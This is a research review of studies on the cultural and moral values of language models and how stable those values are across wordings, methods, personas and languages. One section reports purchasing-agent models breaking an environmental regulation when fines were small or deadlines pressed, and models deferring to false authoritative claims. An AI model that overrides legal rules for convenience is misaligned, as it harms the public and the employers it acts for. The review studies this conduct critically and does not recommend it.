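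When the prompt said that the regulation "now requires" certified suppliers and mentioned no fine, ten of the twelve models chose a certified supplier every time. The other two did so in 96 and 83 percent of trials.

To test whether the models complied out of respect for the law or fear of a penalty, Okamoto and colleagues added a $2,400 fine and said an audit was unlikely. The fine equals the saving from breaking the rule, so a company with a 10 percent chance of getting caught would expect to pay $240 to save $2,400. Someone who obeys the law because it is the law would ignore this calculation. Five models still complied every time, but Gemini 3 Flash fell from 100 to 34 percent and Gemma 4 from 100 to 48. Gemini returned to 100 percent when the fine was large and an audit likely, so once the prompt mentioned a penalty, its compliance depended on how large and likely that penalty was.

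Compliance was less consistent when the prompt stated only that the state had "enacted an environmental regulation covering purchases over $1k". With this wording and no fine, compliance ranged from 19 to 100 percent. Some of the models may have misunderstood the rule rather than disregarded it, because the prompt didn't specify what the regulation required. The study's overall compliance rates, from 43.5 to 89.5 percent, are even harder to interpret because they include prompts in which certified suppliers weren't mandatory, so choosing the cheap supplier was legal.

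Models often deferred to employers over the softly worded regulation. When the prompt included a manager's blanket permission to use any supplier, compliance with the regulation fell to zero in 15 of 48 combinations of model and fine level. Five models complied at most 4 percent of the time when the prompt included a board policy of cutting costs, whatever the fine.

This could be deference to superiors, or the models may have been trying to get the purchase done cheaply and on time, which the manager and the board also wanted. Another result suggests the second explanation. When an employee mentioned an urgent deadline and the fine was small, all twelve models complied with the regulation in 9 percent of trials or fewer. When an employee instead wrote "I know what the regulation says, I'm making the call", GPT-OSS still complied in 67 percent. The deadline gave the employee no extra authority,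 yet it lowered GPT-OSS's compliance more than the claim to be in charge did. A better test of deference would have a manager insist on the expensive supplier with no regulation to justify it.

A general instruction to follow the law whatever the user asks raised average compliance under pressure by 76 points for Grok 4.1 Fast but by only 7 for GLM 4.7 Flash. These findings concern the models' own conduct. When Jeripity Venkata's models advised an employee about challenging a manager, their replies were close to neutral.

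Questionnaires are a poor guide to which models follow rules. Smith School of Business' *The Culture Clash with AI Bots* is an interview with Jordan Loewen-Colón of Queen's University, whose team gave nine models a questionnaire about 19 values. In the versions available in February 2025, the answers from Mistral, Claude and DeepSeek emphasized following rules, while those from Grok and Llama emphasized self-direction. Loewen-Colón tentatively recommends the first three models for work such as medicine, where rules matter a great deal.

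In the purchasing test, however, Llama 4 Maverick was the third most compliant of the twelve models. DeepSeek V3.2 fell from 71 to 20 percent under the softer wording when a small fine was added. The versions differ, so this doesn't contradict the Queen's results, but it is a reason not to choose a hospital's model based on its questionnaire answers. Loewen-Colón himself warns that the same prompt can produce different answers.

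"Rule-following" can also mean something other than obedience. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Psycho-Lexical Approach for Constructing Value Systems in Large Language Models*, analyzed the values in text from 33 models. Their "rule-following" group includes order, prudence, reliability and timeliness. These values may lead an accountant to refuse an instruction to falsify the books.

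### Experts and the user

Models give a lot of weight to claims that merely sound authoritative. Kumar and Chopra (2026), in *Authority Bias in Language Models*, asked eight models trivia questions and added a note attributing a wrong answer to a "verified source". In seven of the eight, the note overturned 45 to 88 percent of the answers that had been right without it. More tentative wording had less effect. In most of the models, a user's claim to be an expert also had less effect than the note, although OLMo-2 responded about equally to both. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the only model that neither kind of claim misled.

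Deference to sources and deference to users have partly separate causes inside the models. Kumar and Chopra found one direction in Qwen3.5's internal activity associated with endorsement by a source and another associated with endorsement by a user. Removing the source direction cut agreement with wrong sources by 69.6 percentage points and with wrong users by 16.8. Removing the user direction cut agreement with wrong sources by 10.8 points and with wrong users by 41.6. Training a model to stop agreeing with its users may therefore leave it just as likely to accept false search results.

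These experiments measure trust in factual claims, and none of them includes an order. The same is true of a medical study that Kumar and Chopra cite, in which models' accuracy fell further when the wrong answer came with stronger professional authority. Trust doesn't imply deference, since a model could believe everything a doctor says about a drug and still tell a patient that she is free to refuse it. Jeripity Venkata's dilemma about therapy can't separate the two either.

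The high autonomy scores in Jeripity Venkata's study suggest that the user may be the authority models respect most on personal decisions. Respecting autonomy is a kind of deference, since it means giving weight to the user's wishes because they are the user's.

### Inherited, credentialed and procedural authority

One hypothesis to explain these results is that models reject authority that comes from birth, age or custom, and accept authority that comes from qualifications or public procedures. They would then defer little to a father and a lot to a doctor or a regulator.

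| Authority | What the hypothesis predicts | What the evidence suggests | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parents and elders | Little deference | Lenient judgments of disobedience; advice that favors the user | Weak |
| Religion | Little deference | Lenient judgments about purity | Very weak |
| The state | Deference to lawful governments | More refusals to criticize repressive governments, but less support for them | Good on refusals, weak on deference |
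| Employers | Deference within the rules | Managers often prevail over a regulation | Moderate, but mixed up with saving money |
| Doctors and scientists | Much deference | Strong trust in "verified" claims | Good on facts, weak on orders |
| Law | Much deference | High compliance with clear commands, little under deadlines | Moderate |
| The user | No clear prediction | Less trusted than a "verified" source on facts, but has the final say on personal choices | Moderate |

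The Oversight Board's results on monarchs don't fit the hypothesis that models question inherited authority. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Llama 4 Maverick each wrote a flyer against King Charles III all five times and refused all five times for King Vajiralongkorn of Thailand. Both kings inherited their thrones, so inheritance can't explain the difference. The purchasing assistants also fit poorly with the hypothesis that models defer to procedural authority, since they overrode a regulation, a clear example of such authority, when faced with a deadline.

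Even so, the evidence is too thin to decide. None of these studies has different authorities give the same order to the same person.

A fair test might involve a man who wants to stay with his sick brother past eight in the evening. In four versions, the order to leave comes from the ward doctor, the hospital's written rules, the uncle who heads the family, or the family's priest. In a fifth, nobody orders him to leave. Every version states that his brother needs rest, gives that as the reason to leave, and mentions no penalty. The hypothesis predicts that, compared with the fifth version, the doctor and the rules will raise the share of replies telling him to leave by more than the uncle and the priest will. The hypothesis would be wrong if the uncle raised it just as much across many such orders. It would also be wrong if none of the four made any difference, because the models would then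 be responding to the reason and not to its source.

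## Whether the lean is stable across questions and methods

A model might tell the eldest daughter to take the job abroad every time she asks, and tell her to stay when she words the question differently. The claim is that models *systematically* favor disruption and individualism, which should mean that the lean points the same way in four respects:

- **Across rewordings:** when the question keeps its meaning but its wording, tone or order of options changes.
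- **Across questions:** when different questions concern the same value.
- **Across ways of asking:** in surveys, in scenarios with fixed options, and in open requests for advice.
- **Across models:** in models of different sizes and from different developers.

Evidence can meet one requirement and fail another. A model that calls abortion justifiable however the question is worded, but rates God as very important, is stable on abortion without being consistently secular. A stable lean can vary in size but not in direction. Repeating the same question word for word tests none of the four requirements.

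### Preferences and answering habits

Models often favor an option because of where it appears in a list. Suppose a model must choose whether a daughter takes a job or stays home. The invented figures below show how often three models pick the job.

| Model | Job listed first | Job listed second | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers the job | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Prefers whatever comes first | 80% | 20% | 50% |
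| Has both tendencies | 90% | 60% | 75% |

A test that always lists the job first can't distinguish the first two models. Averaging the results from both orders estimates a model's preference. Half the difference between those results estimates its habit of favoring an option because of its position, which is 15 percentage points for the third model.

*STONIC* (Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues, 2026) measured how the order of the options affects the choices of openly downloadable models. Order had an effect in all 18 configurations (each a model with fixed settings) that gave enough usable answers. Ten favored the first option and eight the second. Configurations chose the first option between about 39 and 66 percent of the time.

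Some models also agree with almost any statement, whereas people who agree that customs matter to them usually disagree that customs are a burden. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) cites a test by Meyer, Garcia and Wulff of 56 models on 29 psychological questionnaires. Scores on statements worded in opposite directions had correlations of −0.69 to −0.82 in people, but +0.61 to +0.81 in models. If most of a questionnaire's statements are worded in the same direction, a model's habit of agreeing can be mistaken for a value.

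Forcing a model to choose can also create an apparent preference. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) asked GPT-4o to compare the value of human lives in 11 countries. It favored some countries over others when it had no neutral option, but answered "no preference" in every comparison when it had one. The neutral answers may just be a polite way to avoid a sensitive subject, so they aren't necessarily truer than the forced ones.

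*Mind the Gap* (2026) compared the values that models endorse with the values behind their choices in dilemmas. The two matched better when models could give neutral answers about the values. When models could also stay neutral in the dilemmas, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many of them.

*Temperature*, the setting that controls how randomly the software picks each word, can make a slight preference look absolute. At a temperature of zero, the software picks the most probable answer, so a model that gives the secular option a probability of 51 percent in each of 100 dilemmas would pick it all 100 times.

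Refusals make a model's score less certain. Suppose a model refuses 30 of 100 questions and gives secular answers to 49 of the other 70. It scores 70 percent, but if it had answered every question, it could have scored anywhere from 49 to 79 percent. Models also tend to refuse the questions that matter most here. When Nguyen and Ahmad put the ten questions behind the WVS map to 12 models in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026), Llama 3.1 8B refused the ones on homosexuality and abortion in every wording.

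### The same question in other words

Researchers noticed early that a question's wording affects the answer. Johnson (2026), in *Measuring the Machine*, reports that Google's LaMDA answered differently in 2022 depending on whether she worded a question about family with "important", "not important" or "unimportant". Khan and colleagues cite Röttger and colleagues (2024), who found that small changes in phrasing could shift answers by more than the differences between the preferences being studied.

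Khan and colleagues then tested five newer models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 180 survey questions. They reversed the order of the answer scale or asked for the text of an answer instead of its number. These changes often shifted answers by more than the standard deviation between countries.

In a second experiment, the models compared cover letters that GPT-4o had rewritten to sound individualist or collectivist. Telling the models to act as a hiring manager, job applicant or career coach significantly changed their preference between the two, as did changing the number of points on the rating scale. Asking for reasons had no significant effect, nor did asking for separate ratings instead of a comparison. Preferences about power distance were steadier. Only the number of points significantly affected them, and the effect was small.

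Nguyen and Ahmad used 30 versions of the instructions before the map questions, with three tones (neutral, friendly and combative) and ten descriptions of the respondent for each tone. As in the study by Tao and colleagues, the instructions told the model that it was human, so its answers may not match the ones it gives by default.

Ten of the 12 models could be placed on the map. With the neutral tone, all ten were on the self-expression side, with scores from 0.88 to 6.05. Six were on the secular side and four on the traditional side, with secular scores from −1.72 to 3.96. Three sizes of the same Chinese model, Qwen2.5, had secular scores of 3.77, 3.96 and −0.60.

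Changing only the tone moved Mistral 7B by up to 2.41 units, more than half the distance that Tao and colleagues found between GPT-4o and Jordan. Qwen2.5 3B moved by at most 0.11 units. On average, the friendly and combative tones both pushed models further toward secular and self-expression values, so the neutral tone didn't produce the lean.

Nguyen and Ahmad also calculated a noise-to-signal ratio for each model and question:

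noise-to-signal ratio = (variation across repeated runs + variation across wordings) / variation between models

The ratio was above 1 in 49 of 117 cases, including six of the ten questions for GPT-4o. The paper is right that a model's exact position on the map is often unreliable, but a high ratio doesn't count against a lean that all models share. For the same variation with wording, the ratio is higher when models agree more closely with one another. Suppose the models' average ratings of whether homosexuality is justifiable all lie between 8 and 9, with a standard deviation of 0.3, and each model's ratings vary by 0.5 with the wording. The ratio is then at least 0.5/0.3 ≈ 1.7, even though every model is firmly on the tolerant side.

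### Twenty models in 224 scenarios

GYROval, the benchmark by Didenko and colleagues, is the largest test of whether models keep their relative positions when circumstances change. It replaces survey questions with short scenarios, each with two defensible options. There is one scenario for each combination of seven topics, eight values and four roles for the model, which may advise someone, act as an agent, choose on a person's behalf, or judge someone else's behavior. This gives 224 scenarios, though the published file has 225 because one appears twice.

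Of the eight values, agnosticism, relativism, skepticism and defiance belong to a *secular* axis. Autonomy, choice, equality and voice belong to an *emancipative* axis, which is close to self-expression. Because defiance counts as secular, a high secular score could come from resistance to authority as well as a lack of religion.

Twenty models answered each scenario at least 30 times in English at a temperature of zero. Eleven also answered in Russian, and again in English at the temperature their developers recommend. Didenko and colleagues scored each model by the share of its answers on the secular or emancipative side, ranked the models under each condition, and compared the rankings. In the table below, 1 means the order stayed the same and 0 means the rankings were unrelated.

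| What changed | Emancipative axis | Secular axis |
|---|---|---|
| Role | 0.65 | 0.35 |
| Topic | 0.59 | 0.41 |
| English or Russian | 0.90 | 0.79 |
| Temperature | 0.97 | 0.99 |

All of these correlations are higher than chance would produce. The correlations across roles and across topics couldn't have reached 1, because each role and topic has its own scenarios. Even perfectly stable models would have had an average correlation across roles of about 0.80 on the emancipative axis and 0.56 on the secular axis.

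The models' ranking was most stable at the extremes. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came first or second in every role on both axes. In the middle, T-Lite, a Russian model, moved from 19th to fourth on the emancipative axis depending on its role, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b moved from fourth to 18th on the secular axis.

The scores varied much more. Models took the secular or emancipative side in 80 percent of answers when judging someone else's behavior, 67 percent when advising, and 57 percent when acting as agents. A model might therefore approve of a daughter who has already moved abroad but be reluctant to book the ticket for her. By topic, the share ranged from 55 percent for science to 76 percent for family.

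Models can keep the same rank order across roles even when their lean changes. Suppose three models take the secular side in 90, 80 and 70 percent of answers in one role, and in 40, 30 and 20 percent in another. Their order is the same, but all three have switched sides. Five of the 20 real models showed a similar shift. As agents, they picked the second option, which was usually the secular or emancipative one, less than half the time. As judges of other people, all 20 models picked it at least 64 percent of the time.

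With both axes combined, the models' overall scores ranged from 55 percent for Perplexity's Sonar Pro to 84 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5. These scores look like a shared lean, but the order of the options never changed. An automatic check could identify the secular or emancipative option in 141 scenarios, and it came second in 129 of them (91.5 percent). A model with no values at all that picked the second option 61 percent of the time, the strongest such habit in STONIC, would score

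0.915 × 0.61 + 0.085 × 0.39 ≈ 0.59

That is higher than Sonar Pro's score. Fifteen of the 20 models scored above 0.59, so a habit of this size can't explain most of the results. The second options were also slightly longer and more cautiously worded, which may have led some models to choose them.

GYROval also has no human comparison group, so even a high score doesn't establish a lean.

### Questionnaires, choices and free answers

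STONIC tests whether a model shows the same priorities when asked in different ways. Chetvergov and colleagues used 5,144 situations from four existing collections and 35 configurations. The models rated possible responses one at a time, chose between pairs of responses, and wrote their own answers. They also answered a 40-item questionnaire based on Schwartz's ten values.

For each configuration, the researchers could then compare how the ten values ranked under different methods. The median rank correlation between the questionnaire and the free answers was 0.037, based on only 14 configurations, so the values a model endorsed in the questionnaire were almost no help in predicting which ones appeared in its free answers.

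The other methods agreed better. The median correlation was 0.73 between ratings and choices, 0.50 between choices and free answers, and 0.43 between ratings and free answers. The values at the top still changed:

| Method | Leading values |
|---|---|
| Rating responses one at a time | Conformity, benevolence |
| Choosing between two responses | Self-direction, conformity |
| Writing a free answer | Benevolence, security |

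Self-direction was among the top two values only when the models had to choose. At least one of two conservation values, conformity and security, was near the top with every method. A researcher could therefore conclude that the models are independent-minded from paired choices alone, or cautious from free answers alone.

Part of the disagreement probably comes from the scoring. People and models can rate a response directly, but a program has to infer the values in a free answer. Different programs often gave different results for the same text, and the main program found no values in nearly half the answers.

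The models' behavior was also more consistent than their value profiles. In a typical configuration, the model chose the response it had rated higher about 73 percent of the time. In all 17 configurations that allowed a reliable test, the model preferred its own earlier answer to the alternatives. Models may have steady preferences that Schwartz's categories describe poorly, or they may just favor their own style.

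In *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models*, Dang, Kieu and Masud (2026) turned the ten questions behind the WVS map into workplace, family and legal dilemmas. For example, a question about religion became a company's plan to replace religious holidays with elective ones. They tested small versions of Llama, Qwen and Gemma, and avoided refusals by measuring each model's probabilities of answering "A" or "B" instead of reading its text.

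All three models looked more secular and more self-expressive in the dilemmas than under direct questioning, which had already placed them toward the Western corner of the map. The lean therefore had the same direction under both methods. The increase in its size is harder to interpret, because Dang and colleagues converted the probability of a choice into a position on the survey's scale. If a model picks the secular option with a probability of 0.95, the conversion puts its rating of God's importance at 10 − 9 × 0.95 = 1.45 out of 10. But a high probability of choosing an option doesn't necessarily indicate a strong value, since a person who only slightly prefers elective holidays might vote for them every time.

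The dilemmas may also measure something other than what the original questions do. For example, a devout Hindu in a mostly Christian company could favor elective holidays to celebrate Diwali. When 65 Vietnamese respondents answered both versions, their answers were significantly related for six of the ten topics.

In Pourdavood's study, Claude Sonnet 4's advice was milder than its survey answers, so scenarios don't reliably reveal stronger values than surveys do.

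### The task around the question

Users often ask models for an essay, a speech or a post rather than an opinion. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) tested how much this affects models' choices. The study presented five models with the same choices in a plain question and while they were writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The models compared countries on traits such as having "better vibes" or being more democratic, and ranked 50 outcomes such as saving lives or receiving money.

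For Llama 3.3 70B, changing the setting significantly altered the country choices in 37 percent of comparisons. Paraphrasing did so in 10 percent and changing the temperature in 5 percent. Compared with their own averages, all five models were more favorable to the Global South in video scripts and more favorable to the Global North when answering a plain question. A plain survey question is therefore not a neutral baseline.

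The overall ranking of the 50 outcomes was similar across settings, with an average correlation of 0.96, but 61 percent of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two settings. None of the outcomes concerned tradition or religion. A model could plausibly defend filial duty more warmly in a wedding speech than in a questionnaire, but the experiment didn't test this.

### What survives a change of method

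Some answers hardly change. Claude Sonnet 4's survey answers were almost the same with and without a system prompt. In GYROval, the scores of Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Mistral Medium 3.1 varied by at most 12 percentage points across roles on either axis, whereas those of A-vibe, a Russian model, varied by 50 points on the secular axis. Letting five models reason before answering left 90 to 97 percent of their choices unchanged. These results show that models' answers are not just noise.

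Much of the evidence of instability also comes from small models, though larger models can be unstable too. GPT-4o did poorly on Nguyen and Ahmad's noise test, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most sensitive to its setting among the five models Trhlik and colleagues tested.

Some of the claim's four parts hold up much better than others. The table below also includes self-expression, which isn't one of the four but is the most consistent finding.

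| Lean | Across rewordings | Across questions | Across ways of asking | Across models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-expression | Mostly holds | Strongest on tolerance and gender | Holds, but its size varies | Holds for nearly all |
| Secular values | Position shifts with tone | Mixed, with many refusals about God | Holds in three small models | Fails |
| Individualism | Little tested for family advice | Strong on marriage and women's careers, weaker elsewhere | Recommendations are more individualist than the reasons models give | Holds in the few models tested |
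| Novelty-seeking | Reverses when the same policy is already in force | Growth wins in personal dilemmas, caution in policy | Fails: forced choices favor growth, free replies favor caution | Both patterns appear in several models |
| Resistance to authority | Compliance drops when a rule is worded softly | Depends on the authority | Questionnaires predict conduct poorly | Varies widely |

The lean toward self-expression comes closest to being systematic. The lean toward individualism could be systematic in advice about marriage and women's careers, but most of the evidence comes from one wording of each dilemma. Novelty-seeking and resistance to authority, which make up "disruption", don't meet the standard for a systematic lean.

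## Whether a stated country, a persona or another language changes the lean

People often write to a model in Hindi or Arabic, mention where they live, or ask it to play a character, and any of these can change its answers. The size of the change depends partly on what the model has to do, and studies often treat three different requests as one.

Take a question about marriage: should a woman of 26 marry a man her parents have chosen, whom she has met twice? A researcher could put it to a model in three ways:

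- **Role-play:** "Answer as a 26-year-old woman from Lucknow."
- **Prediction:** "What share of young women in Lucknow would say yes?"
- **Advice:** "I'm 26 and live in Lucknow. Should I marry him?"

Suppose 70 percent of such women would say yes. A good role-player would say yes in about seven runs out of ten, since it plays one woman at a time. A good forecaster would answer 70 percent every time. A good adviser might suggest that she meet him a few more times, and might suggest the same if the share were 50 percent. Local opinion still matters because it affects the consequences of refusing, but it doesn't determine what she should do.

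A model can therefore handle one request well and another badly. If it advises her to refuse, that doesn't show that it misjudges opinion in Lucknow. (An instruction to answer as "an average Indian" mixes role-play with prediction, because no individual Indian is average.)

### Playing a person from a named country

In *LLMs and Cultural Values*, Bulté and Rigouts Terryn (2025) gave ten models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 63 questions from Hofstede's questionnaire and the World Values Survey. They used 11 languages, each paired with one country. In some prompts, they used the local language and told the model to reply as a human. In others, they told it to reply as a person from the country, either in the local language or in English.

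The table shows how closely the models' answers to 23 WVS questions matched the average answers in the country each prompt was aimed at. A correlation of 1 would mean that a model's answers rose and fell from question to question exactly as the country's did.

| Country | Local language only | Persona, local language | Persona, English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| United States | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
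| Germany | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| Japan | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| Egypt | 0.26 | 0.41 | 0.48 |
| Russia | 0.23 | 0.39 | 0.46 |
| China | 0.38 | 0.53 | 0.43 |
| Iran | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.42 |
| Brazil | 0.36 | 0.44 | 0.40 |
| Turkey | 0.28 | 0.43 | 0.32 |
| India | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.20 |

Naming a country usually brought the models' answers closer to those of its people, but the four countries the models matched best were far ahead before being named and remained so afterward. Japan is among them because Japanese respondents answer these questions much as Germans, Dutch people and Americans do. When the models had to answer in English as an Indian, their answers matched Americans' (0.72) far better than Indians'.

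In English, the Arab persona matched Iranians (0.67), Turks (0.62) and Indians (0.57) better than it matched Egyptians (0.48), the only Arab respondents in the comparison. Its answers seem to reflect a generic traditional society rather than a particular one. The Egyptian figure is less certain than the others, though, because the WVS left out four questions about sex and sexuality in Egypt.

A persona can exaggerate the differences between countries, as it did for religion. On a scale from 1 (very important) to 4 (not at all important), Indians gave religion an average of 1.56 and Germans 2.73, a difference of 1.17. The models averaged 2.70 in Hindi and 2.71 in German when no country was stated. When asked in English to be an Indian or a German, they averaged 1.27 and 3.28, a difference of 2.01, which is nearly twice the real one. The Iranian and Turkish personas, however, were slightly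 less religious than actual Iranians and Turks.

On some questions, the prompts hardly moved the models' answers toward local opinion. Averaged over the three kinds of prompt, the models rated the justifiability of homosexuality at 7.75 out of 10 for Iran, where people rated it 1.60, and at 9.85 for Brazil, where people rated it 4.95. In Egypt, 82 percent of respondents chose religious faith as one of the most important qualities for children to learn, and 56 percent chose obedience. The models' figures were 31 and 11 percent. Faith and obedience came near the end of a fixed list, which may have lowered the models' figures a little.

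Some open-ended remarks were plainly caricatures. Llama sometimes began with "Comrade" when playing a Russian, and Gemini, playing a Dutch person, wrote of dreaming of leading bicycle tours past windmills and cheese factories.

### What a persona can reveal about the default

A persona can specify values instead of a country. Greco and colleagues listed ten cultural variables, such as religiosity, national pride and trust, and had a model write a character for each of the 93,312 combinations of their levels. They then had a model answer the ten questions behind the WVS map as each character. The characters covered a much wider area of the map than countries do.

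So a model that gives secular, self-expressive answers by default can also give very traditional ones. But the experiment is partly circular, because Greco and colleagues built the characters from much the same WVS indicators that they then measured. A model playing a character described as devout can answer a question about God by repeating the description. The result doesn't show that the model can answer as devout people would on topics the description leaves out.

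The characters' home countries are more revealing, because the instructions specified values and left the model to pick a plausible country. North America and Europe dominated, and the United States was the most common country. The model tended to place characters in the West by default, even when asked for people of every outlook.

Comparing a model's answers with and without personas can also help locate its default by showing which personas it resembles. In *Calibrated to Whom?*, Asseri and Asseri (2026) tested JEV, a TypeSafe AI model that gives a probability for each answer option and never writes text. They asked it Hofstede's 24 questions in English and Arabic, with 12 Saudi personas, 12 matching American personas, and no persona.

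They treated each set of answers as a point with six coordinates, one for each of Hofstede's dimensions. On a line from the average American persona (0) to the average Saudi persona (1), JEV's default lay at 0.08 in English and 0.06 in Arabic. With only two nationalities compared, the default had to be nearer to one of them, and in English it was not very close to either. It was 61 points away from the line, which is only about 100 points long.

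Asseri and Asseri also compared the difference between the Saudi and American personas, *d*, with the difference between the two countries in Hofstede's scores, *h*. Both are lists of six numbers. They calculated

share covered = (*d* · *h*) / |*h*|²

discrepancy = |*d* − *h*| / |*h*|

The share measures how far the personas differ in the right direction, while the discrepancy also counts differences in other directions. In English the share was 87 percent, but the discrepancy was 62 percent. The personas fell 12.9 percent short in the right direction and differed by 61.0 percent of the reference length in other directions. Together these two errors give the discrepancy, √(0.129² + 0.610²) ≈ 0.62.

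Much of the deviation came from long-term orientation, where the Saudi personas scored 33 points below the American ones, while in Hofstede's data Saudi Arabia scores 10 points above the United States. JEV's Saudi personas put more weight on national pride and on doing favors for friends, both of which the scale counts as short-term. On individualism, the personas differed by 73.6 points and the countries by 66. Reporting only the share would have hidden the error on long-term orientation.

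These results may not carry over to chatbots, since JEV can't give advice. It's also hard to get a true default from chatbots to compare with the personas. When Bulté and Rigouts Terryn gave no perspective, the models alternated between answering as people and as software. GPT-4 sometimes rated leisure very important and sometimes not at all important, on the grounds that an AI needs none. The researchers therefore left those answers out of their main analysis and used a model told to be human as their baseline.

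An inaccurate persona doesn't show what the model's default views are either. An Egyptian persona could sound too secular because the model's default views carry over, because the model knows little about Egypt, or because the developer trained the model not to condemn homosexuality in any persona.

### Writing in another language

In *Measuring Ideological Variations in Large Language Models*, Han and Liu put 260 World Values Survey questions to GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 4 Maverick, Qwen 3 and DeepSeek Chat v3, in English, simplified Chinese and traditional Chinese. They asked each question 300 times and compared the full spread of answers rather than the averages. The answers clustered by language more than by model, so DeepSeek's English answers were closer to GPT's English answers than to its own Chinese ones.

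Han and Liu's paper, a preliminary draft, compared the effect of language with the effect of the model and didn't vary the stated country, so it doesn't necessarily conflict with studies in which a stated country matters more than language. On most questions, the answers in different languages were also nearly the same.

The models gave very similar answers in simplified and traditional Chinese, even though the simplified questions came from the survey in mainland China and the traditional ones from the survey in Taiwan, two societies with very different politics. The models seem to have responded to Chinese as a language more than to either society, so differences between languages don't have to be cultural.

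Political writing follows the same pattern. In *Clash of Languages*, Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues (2026) had 11 models write supporting, opposing and neutral passages on 14 topics in 16 languages. For each model, topic and language, they measured where the neutral passages fell between the supporting and opposing ones. Language accounted for 62 percent of the systematic variation and the choice of model for 12 percent. But only 12 percent of the total variation was systematic, so language explained about 7.5 percent of it. Most of the rest came from differences between prompts on the same topic in the same language.

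Almost none of the language effect was a consistent shift toward one side across topics. A language could move the models toward one side on democracy and toward the other on gender, and the pattern matched measured cultural values no better than chance. All 11 models received the same translated phrases, so the translations may have caused some of the effect.

Bulté and Rigouts Terryn varied both the prompt language and the stated country. Changing only the language altered the models' answers about as much as naming a country in an English prompt, but only naming the country consistently moved the answers toward those of people in that country. Across countries, the average correlation with human answers to individual World Values Survey questions was 0.23 when only the language changed and 0.44 when an English prompt named the country. On Hofstede's cultural dimensions, the correlations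 were 0.10 and 0.53, respectively.

Using the local language sometimes weakens a persona's effect. The difference between JEV's Saudi and American personas covered 87 percent of the reference difference in English but only 62 percent in Arabic. For example, the Saudi personas agreed more strongly than the American ones in English that employees should never break an organization's rules, but both groups gave the same answer in Arabic.

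Writing in one's own language doesn't reliably remove the lean. Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026), in *Multilingual large language models and cultural diversity*, asked GPT-4o mini moral questions in the languages of each country's own survey, and its answers still matched Western countries best. Its answers on homosexuality, abortion and divorce clustered around typical Western values. Its answers also condemned tax evasion and bribery in nearly every language, but that position is stricter than most populations hold and has little to do with secularism or individualism.

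### Predicting a country's values, now and in the past

Newer models are good at predicting national averages. In *Accurate in space, unreliable in time*, Daryani, Bogen and Daepp (2026) asked four recent models (GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Qwen3.6-Plus and Gemini 3.6 Flash) to predict how a population of adults would split across the answers to the ten questions behind the WVS map. They covered 40 countries and compared the predictions with survey results from Waves 4 to 7 (about 1999 to 2023).

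When the prompt named no country, the models' answers were on average 0.49 to 0.62 units from a country's latest position on the map. Naming the country cut this error to between 0.15 and 0.24. For comparison, the average country is 0.40 units from the center of the map. The error was smallest for Iran (0.09) and largest for Thailand (0.40). Some of this accuracy may come from recall of published WVS results.

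A small lean remained even in the forecasts. Claude, GPT and Qwen placed countries too far toward self-expression, and Gemini showed no such bias. On the traditional-secular axis, Claude, GPT and Gemini erred slightly toward tradition and Qwen slightly toward secular values, so the error toward self-expression was more consistent across the models.

The models did worse on change. Over these two decades most of the 40 countries moved toward secular and self-expression values, which is roughly what modernization theory predicts. A model could get most directions right by telling that story about every country. To find out whether the models knew more than that, Daryani and colleagues compared each predicted step between two waves with the real step, then shuffled the predicted steps and compared again:

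timing signal = agreement in the right order − average agreement after shuffling

Suppose a country moves first toward self-expression and later toward secular values, but a model predicts a diagonal move toward both each time. Each predicted step is 45 degrees off, and shuffling the steps doesn't change that, so the timing signal is zero even though the predictions match the general trend.

Gemini was the only model with a clear timing signal in every version of the test. Qwen had none, although it came closest to matching the full size of the changes. In the ten countries that moved steadily in one direction, the models captured 45 to 68 percent of the typical movement. They also overstated the movement in four stable countries.

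The models had even more trouble reproducing reversals. Six countries, including India, Japan and Zimbabwe, changed direction sharply during the period. In four of the 24 combinations of country and model, the model reproduced both the change in direction and at least half of the movement.

Daryani and colleagues also conclude that the models' information about countries is out of date. They prompted the models without giving a year and found which survey wave was closest to the answer for each country. On average, that wave was 4.5 to 7 years older than the latest one. But any mismatch with the latest wave counts as a lag, because there is no later wave to match. Most of the countries had three waves and the rest had four, so picking a wave at random would give an average lag of about 1.2 waves. Claude's was 0.97 and Gemini's 0.67. Some of the lag, especially Claude's, could therefore be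 ordinary error rather than old information. Adding the year of the latest survey to the prompt made almost no difference to the models' accuracy, which is better evidence that they are poor at distinguishing between periods.

These were forecasts, but a persona probably draws on the same knowledge. A model playing a young Indonesian could make her slightly more liberal than her mother because modernization usually makes younger generations more liberal, even if hers is more conservative. It could also give her opinions from an older survey. Either character would sound plausible, so a user unfamiliar with Indonesia would be unlikely to notice the error.

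### Why some studies find large shifts and one finds almost none

Cultural prompting brought GPT models closer to 71 to 81 percent of countries in the study by Tao and colleagues, whereas naming the user's country hardly changed Claude Sonnet 4's advice in Pourdavood's. The two studies made different requests, and so did the others:

| Study | Request | What the researchers scored | Effect of naming a country |
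|---|---|---|---|
| Tao and colleagues | Role-play | A number on the survey's scale | Large for many countries |
| Bulté and Rigouts Terryn | Role-play | A number on the survey's scale | Moderate, with a persistent pull toward four countries |
| Daryani and colleagues | Prediction | A predicted spread of answers | Large, and mostly accurate |
| Jeripity Venkata | Advice | Two other models' ratings of the reply | About half a point on a five-point scale |
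| Pourdavood | Advice | Another model's rating of the reply | Almost none |

The contrast probably comes mostly from what the model is asked to do. A model asked to play an Egyptian or forecast Egyptian opinion has to reflect Egyptian views in its answer. A model asked to advise an Egyptian parent about a gay son doesn't have to, and could give the same advice it would give a Swedish parent even if it can accurately predict what most Egyptians think.

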